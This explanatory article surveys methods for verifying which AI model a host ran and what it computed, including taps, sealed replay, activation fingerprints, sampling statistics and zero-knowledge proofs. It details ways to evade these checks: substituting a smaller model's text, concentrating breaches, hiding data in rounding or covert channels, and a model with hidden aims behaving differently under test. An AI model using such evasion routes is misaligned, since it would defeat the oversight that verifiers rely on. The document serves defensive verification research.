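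On present evidence, an activation reading can justify an investigation but cannot by itself support a finding about a model's aims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs in much this way, looking for themes that recur over several tokens and then testing the resulting hypotheses by other means. For example, when Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions showed early on that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

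A verifier outside the company usually cannot search the training data or alter activations to see how the model's behaviour changes. With only a customer account, it can change its prompts and check whether the behaviour changes. This could confirm that a model behaves differently when it appears to be under test, but it has the same limits as any other black-box test.

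## What declarations, commitments and replay add

A verifier can recompute activations later by replaying the exact tokens through the model's weights, so it doesn't have to capture them while they exist. The tokens of a 9,000-token conversation with Llama 3.1 70B take up about 36 KB, and replaying them can regenerate the residual stream after every layer, which would take about 11 GiB to store. A replay can also write out the attention shares, which the original chips never stored.

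The verifier still has to know that the host hasn't changed the records in the meantime. The host therefore commits to its inputs, outputs and weights when it uses them by giving the verifier a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint that hides the data but no longer matches if anyone changes a single bit. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the host has to produce the data behind them. Few hosts would hand over weights or customers' conversations, so the replay takes place in a sealed environment, a group of isolated computers that releases only an agreed result.

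### One request from start to finish

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* combines these steps in one design. The paper is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It assumes that the host and the verifier are rival states, and that neither trusts chips the other has made. The design therefore doesn't rely on attestation, which would require both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer. The host's accelerators are divided into groups of perhaps a few hundred. Every link between a group and the outside world has a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable.

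A user's question enters one of these groups and the answer leaves over the same link, mixed with file transfers and other users' conversations. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches of packets, without working out where one conversation ends and the next begins. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two, so the host and the verifier receive the same ones. The host recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap has sent the verifier nothing else. The host also keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request.

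Weeks later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the selection includes this question. The host now has to put the original traffic, the manifest entries and the technical details of the run into the sealed environment in the host's data centre. At least three separate computer systems there receive the same data. The host trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the third. Each system checks the data against the hashes, reconstructs the conversation and reruns the model on it. The accelerators that do the heavy computing receive the input but not the host's claimed result, so a compromised one can't just return the expected answer.

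The three systems then check whether the run complied with the agreement, for example whether the model was on an approved list. Nothing leaves until their verdicts agree. If they find no problem, the verifier gets back only the hashes it asked about. If the data are missing or don't match their hash, the host fails the challenge. If the replay gives a different output, the host may have misdescribed the run, or there may have been a technical fault.

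The sealed environment computes every activation for the request, but the verifier receives none of them. As with the interlock, the verifier would need an approved program, such as a probe, to run inside and return a short result. Unlike a live reader, the verifier could examine a conversation from today with a probe invented next year, since Cankaya's environment accepts new programs, and could have the run repeated with an edited prompt. Repeating the run this way is a better test of why the model gave an answer than reading its activations once.

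### What exists and what is still on paper

| Part of the design | What already exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | commercial devices; Deutsche Börse used 60 to record traffic on its Frankfurt exchange | a tap that two hostile parties can both rely on |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | a prototype on a programmable network switch | a version in fixed circuits |
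| Exact replay | a software emulator for one small model | an efficient version for large models |
| Sealed environment | simpler systems that analyse measurements of nuclear warheads and release only a pass or a fail | one that can run a language model |
| Checks on memory contents | early experiments with wiping memory | a timing test that can tell one server's memory from another's |

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) worked out the tap's design in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. A host could hide messages in parts of a packet's header that normally hold arbitrary numbers, so their device overwrites those parts with random numbers. Both sides contribute to these numbers, and each commits to its contribution before either side reveals its own, so neither can choose the result alone. The researchers have specified the device but not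 built it. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The host would have to store everything the tap hashes. A service that streams its answers wraps each token in about 200 bytes of packaging, so a host that produces a billion tokens a day would have to store about 200 GB a day for answers alone. The researchers want to place the tap where traffic has already been decrypted. If the host also encrypts traffic inside the data centre, it has to keep the keys too, because otherwise nobody can replay what the tap recorded.

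### How many cases to check

Replaying every request would double the work or worse, so the verifier relies on random samples. If a share *p* of all cases breaks the rules, each random check has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on a harmless one. The probability that *k* checks find at least one breach is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 0.1% of cases in breach and 3,000 checks, this gives 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%.

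| Random checks | Probability of finding a breach if 0.1% of cases are in breach | The same if 1% are in breach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | practically 100% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of requests, so 3,000 checks give the same assurance on a service with 17 billion requests a day as on one with a million. Larger services therefore don't need more checks, but a breach affecting 0.1% of 17 billion requests would still affect 17 million. If a verifier were looking for one particular conversation among a million, 3,000 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of including it. Sampling can show that a breach isn't routine, but it provides little evidence about rare events.

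The formula also assumes that every case is in the record and that each check is reliable. If a host keeps its breaches out of the record, no number of checks will find them. If a replay detects only half of the breaches it examines, the 95% chance of finding at least one falls to 78%, and the verifier needs about 6,000 checks to restore it. If a check wrongly fails once in a thousand times, an honest host has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 3,000 checks.

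The checks must also be independent. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives an example in which the verifier replays 50 batches of 64 conversations each. It counts these as 3,200 checks, which would detect a breach rate of 0.1% with 96% probability. That probability holds if the breaches are scattered at random, but if the host concentrates them in 0.1% of its batches, the verifier has in effect made 50 checks and the probability falls to about 5%.

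### Fingerprints of activations

A replay shows what the declared model computes on the recorded text. To connect the replay to the original run, the host can record something about the activations as the model produces them. An ordinary hash usually won't work, because rounding differs slightly between machines and even a tiny difference changes the hash completely. Researchers have therefore designed fingerprints that tolerate small differences.

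*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a fingerprint of the last hidden vector once every 32 tokens, keeping only the 128 largest numbers because rounding affects large numbers least. To save space, it stores a polynomial that passes through the chosen points instead of each number and its position. If the number at position 1 were 5 and the one at position 3 were 9, the host could send the coefficients 2 and 3 of the line 2x + 3 instead of four numbers. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token, compared with 16 KiB for the full vector in Llama 3.1 70B.

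The verifier replays the text, finds the 128 largest numbers in its own vector and compares them with those from the polynomial. The check fails if more than 38 of them have a different power of two, or if the remaining digits differ too much. In honest runs on different chips and with different attention software, at most 28 powers of two differed. At least 67 differed when the researchers added a hidden instruction to the prompt, even one that only told the model to praise tacos. A verifier can often tell from the fingerprint whether the text it was given is complete.

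Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, propose, compresses a hidden vector differently. The host and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix P, with as many columns as the vector has numbers but only a few rows. The host computes

f = P a

from its activation *a*, and the verifier does the same with its own. The distance between the two results shows how far apart the activations are, since random projections roughly preserve distances.

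A third method, SVIP (2024), uses a small network trained for each model. According to Ong and colleagues, this network turns the last layer's activations into a fingerprint that the verifier can compare with a label derived from the input.

| | SVIP | TOPLOC | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the host supplies | output of a specially trained network | the 128 largest numbers in the last hidden vector, every 32 tokens | a few random mixtures of the numbers in a hidden vector |
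| Data per token | 20 KB | 8 bytes | adjustable, often under 1 byte |
| What the verifier needs | a network trained by a trusted third party, and a secret | the weights and the complete input | the weights, the complete input and the shared seed |
| Reported errors | 3% false alarms, 4.4% misses | none in its own tests | near-perfect detection of 4-bit weights from 2 tokens |

The figures for SVIP come from Ong and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, TOPLOC. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 3,000 checks of an honest host would produce about 90 false alarms. They also point out that a host could pose as a customer to obtain SVIP's secret. In their comparison, SVIP added 1.7 milliseconds per token to the host's work, while TOPLOC added 0.26. SVIP's check took 5.6 milliseconds and TOPLOC's took 81. Replay accounts for most of TOPLOC's time, but it also gives the verifier the activations.

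TOPLOC's clean record depends on which changes its designers, Ong and colleagues, tested. It easily distinguished different models and prompts, but they found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and they expect slight retraining to be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues compared TOPLOC with Activation-DiFR on a subtle change, storing the key-value cache in 8 bits. For Llama 3.1 8B, Activation-DiFR needed about 0.3 bytes per token to detect the change almost perfectly, and TOPLOC needed 0.6. A verifier needs more data to reach the same confidence if it uses a different type of chip from the host's. In a test of that case with a Qwen model, the figures were 7 and 32 bytes per token.

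TOPLOC is already in use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model with answers generated on strangers' machines. The project's validators check a random selection of the work, reward valid batches and penalise invalid ones. A check can run up to 100 times as fast as the original generation, because the model can process a finished text all at once instead of token by token.

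### Text the declared model didn't write

The same shortcut lets a dishonest host cheat. The host could have a small model write the answer, then run the declared model once over the finished text and take the fingerprints from that run. The fingerprints would pass, because the declared model produces those activations when it reads that text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. Karvonen and colleagues write that a matching fingerprint proves "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

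If a host declares a large model but answers with a small one, the customer pays for a better model than the one that answered, and a verifier interested in internal state would be badly misled. If the small model had a hidden aim and wrote a deceptive answer, the replay would yield the large model's activations as it read that answer. The aim might not appear in those activations at all, even though they were computed correctly.

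The verifier therefore has to check how the host chose each token. Many inference engines generate random noise from a seed, add it to the model's scores, and take the token with the highest total. If "yes" has a score of 2.0 and "no" has 1.5, noise of 0.1 and 0.9 brings the totals to 2.1 and 2.4, and the engine picks "no". Token-DiFR, the other method in the same paper, has the verifier generate the same noise from the seed and repeat the choice. If the host had returned "yes", the gap of 0.3 would count against it, because rounding normally changes the choice only when two totals are almost equal.

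In tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, so the host had little freedom to substitute its own text. The method detected 4-bit weights within 300 tokens and an 8-bit cache within about 1,000 to 5,000. It adds nothing to the host's workload, but the host has to disclose its sampling procedure and let the verifier know the seed. The host also mustn't choose the seed freely, or it could try different seeds until it got an answer it liked.

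If the host refuses, the verifier can still ask for answers at temperature zero, where the engine adds no noise and always picks the highest-scoring token. But the host could then run the genuine model only for those requests. Karvonen and colleagues also haven't tested the method with speculative decoding.

Some hosts might adopt such checks for their own benefit. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A routine replay could have caught it sooner.

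### Replay to the last bit

All these tolerances exist because the same model can give slightly different numbers on the same input. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the software picks the order partly based on how many conversations it is handling at that moment.

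Cankaya found that differences between repeated runs are rarely random. He ran models in unmodified inference engines on several types of Nvidia chip, and repeated runs matched bit for bit when he kept the conditions the same. The number of other users' texts affected the results, but their content did not. The only random source he found was in certain programs for weights stored as small whole numbers, where parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

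To repeat a run exactly, the verifier has to know:

- the model of accelerator;
- the exact weights, in the number format the host uses;
- how the host splits the model over its chips, both for reading the prompt and for writing the answer;
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels;
- the batch size, meaning the number of conversations the chips handle together, at every step.

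The first four seldom change. The batch size changes constantly, so the host has to log one whole number per step. If its software mixes prompts and answers in the same step, the host must also record which are which and how long each one is. To reproduce the choice of tokens, the verifier also needs the sampling settings and the seed.

Approximate replay can miss some changes to a run. When Cankaya repeated an A100 run on an H100, changing how the weights were compressed produced a difference about 27 times as large as the one between the chips. Changing the batch size produced a difference no larger than the one between the chips, so a host could add an undeclared conversation to a batch without the verifier noticing. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies a related risk, that a host or an intruder hides data in the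 choice between tokens that rounding makes equally defensible. Approximate replay limits how much data can be hidden this way but can't prevent it entirely.

A computation can be replayed exactly on a different kind of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia accelerators on an ordinary processor. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, its feed-forward results matched those of four types of chip bit for bit. Its attention results also matched an A100's exactly, in a test that compared 71 million numbers. The main exception was short texts on the H100. At 100 tokens, 38% of the results of one matrix multiplication differed, because Nvidia's library had switched to a kernel whose workings aren't public. The emulator doesn't yet cover training or mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models.

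With exact replay, an ordinary hash works as a fingerprint again. The host can hash one vector near the end of the computation, and a match confirms practically everything that led to it. The check either passes or fails, which avoids the false alarms that accumulate over thousands of approximate checks. Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would keep three server processors busy for a day. Imitating the rounding would multiply this by at least ten, which would still be a small amount of computing for a large host.

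A host can also use kernels that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. These once reduced a system's output by about 20%, but the developer DeepSeek says that its V4 model uses them with little loss. They make replay easier because nobody has to log the batch size. But they also prevent an extra conversation in the batch from changing the activations of the others. A verifier who wants to count hidden conversations may therefore prefer kernels whose results vary with batch size, even though they make replay harder.

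### Proofs instead of replay

A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need for a sealed environment. It lets the verifier check that a committed model produced a given output from a given input, without seeing the weights or the private data. The host does most of the work, because it has to translate the whole computation into a provable form.

zkLLM (2024) is the usual benchmark for the cost. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, it took 986 seconds to prepare the commitment and 803 seconds for the proof. Ong and colleagues conclude that an answer of 2,000 tokens would need 23 days for the first step and 18 for the second, because they count a separate proof for every token. Cankaya counts 803 seconds for the whole text, since one pass over a finished conversation covers up to 2,048 tokens at once. His reading fits an audit better, because by then the text is complete. As with replay,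 though, a proof of that pass doesn't show how the host chose the tokens.

Cankaya then combines proofs with sampling. In a fleet of 200,000 accelerators, 100 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If no proof failed, the verifier could say with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests were in breach. This calculation is for a 13-billion-weight model. A model 100 times as large would need ten times as many accelerators if the computation per proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has so far. The calculation also uses zkLLM's proving time for 2,048 tokens, whereas the average request in Cankaya's other paper has about 6,000.

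The scheme Anchuri and colleagues published in 2026 needs much less computation because it drops the full proof. The host commits to all the intermediate values of a run, and the verifier checks only a few at random. A single check can miss a false run, especially if the check falls on an early layer, so the scheme depends on repeated checks and on penalties that deter cheating.

Another weakness of proofs is that they work with whole numbers, while accelerators use rounded fractions, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the answer. The effect on the model's quality is tiny, but nobody has yet reproduced a chip's exact rounding inside such a proof. Most proof systems also require the host to publish the architecture, and a proof gives the verifier no activations. The host could in principle extend the proof to include the score of an agreed probe,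 but the verifier would learn nothing else about the internal state.

### Declared and undeclared work

A replay can only cover work that the host has declared. The most detailed form of declaration is a compute graph, which lists every operation in a computation and the data that passes between them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the graph might identify a particular 32 MiB array as an 8,192 by 2,048 part of layer 40's attention output matrix. Someone reading raw memory would have to infer this from patterns in the numbers. A verifier with the graph can run it and check whether it gives the recorded output. Under Petrie and Aarne's idea, the computation is described before it runs, so a device could even compare each operation with the list as it happens. Cankaya's manifest is less demanding because the host writes it afterwards.

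Classifiers that read power or chip counters can flag a training run the host never declared, but they return only a label with an error rate and no activations. A declaration lets a verifier check a job's contents exactly. That check doesn't cover jobs the host left out, so the verifier also needs a way to find out whether the declarations are complete.

Cankaya's main answer is to require that everything leaving the machines follow from something the host has declared. Cankaya and colleagues note that taps on the outside links make it hard to get the results of hidden work out, though they don't directly prevent the work. A host could still try radio signals or the power line. Cankaya thinks such channels can realistically be held below kilobits per second, but not eliminated. That limit protects much better against the theft of a model than against a secret conversation with one. At one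 kilobit a second, smuggling out the weights of Llama 3.1 70B would take about 36 years. But a token from its vocabulary needs only 17 bits, so the same channel could carry almost 60 tokens of text a second, faster than most people read.

The verifier can also compare declared work with what the machines could have done. If four H100s handle 32 conversations in steps of 15 milliseconds, they can produce about 2,100 tokens a second. A host that declares 1,400 leaves about a third of the time unexplained. The chips may have been idle, and a power meter could help confirm that.

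Llama also leaves enough spare memory on its four chips for a second model. The verifier could fill that space with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it under a deadline. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a host that had used the space for something else would answer late. But the host needs that space for its key-value cache, and Cankaya expects a test of a whole group of machines to take tens of minutes. No one has yet shown that a probe on the network can measure this timing difference reliably.

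### When the host refuses

| Method | Cooperation it needs | What happens if the host refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | access to every outside link, and storage of all traffic | the verifier has no independent record of what the machines received and sent |
| Sealed replay | the original data, the weights and the details of the run | the verifier is left with hashes it can't open |
| TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR | a change to the serving software; for a closed model, also the weights | the verifier can replay an open model, but can't tie the activations to the original run |
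| Token-DiFR | the seed and the sampling procedure; for a closed model, also the weights | for an open model, only requests at temperature zero remain testable |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | the host's computing time, and usually the architecture | the verifier has only the host's word for which model ran |
| Declared compute graph | a complete account of the work | the verifier has to classify the work from outside |
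| Memory challenges | pauses in service and an answer to each challenge | the verifier can't rule out a second model |

If a host never agreed to these checks, its refusal is weak evidence of cheating, because it may simply want to protect its product. If it agreed, handed over hashes and then fails to open one, that is strong evidence. Suppose 5% of hosts cheat, cheating hosts fail an audit half the time, and honest hosts fail 1% of the time because of lost files or faulty hardware. A failure then raises the probability of cheating from 5% to about 72%, but more than a quarter of the hosts that failed would be honest. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of further disclosures that would eventually establish whether a failure was a fault or a deception.

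None of this recovers the activations. If a host deletes a conversation after the verifier has asked for it, the hash proves that there was a record to hand over, but nobody can reconstruct the conversation from it. The verifier could replay the run only if it had the tokens and weights from elsewhere, such as the tokens from its own customer account and the weights from a published model.
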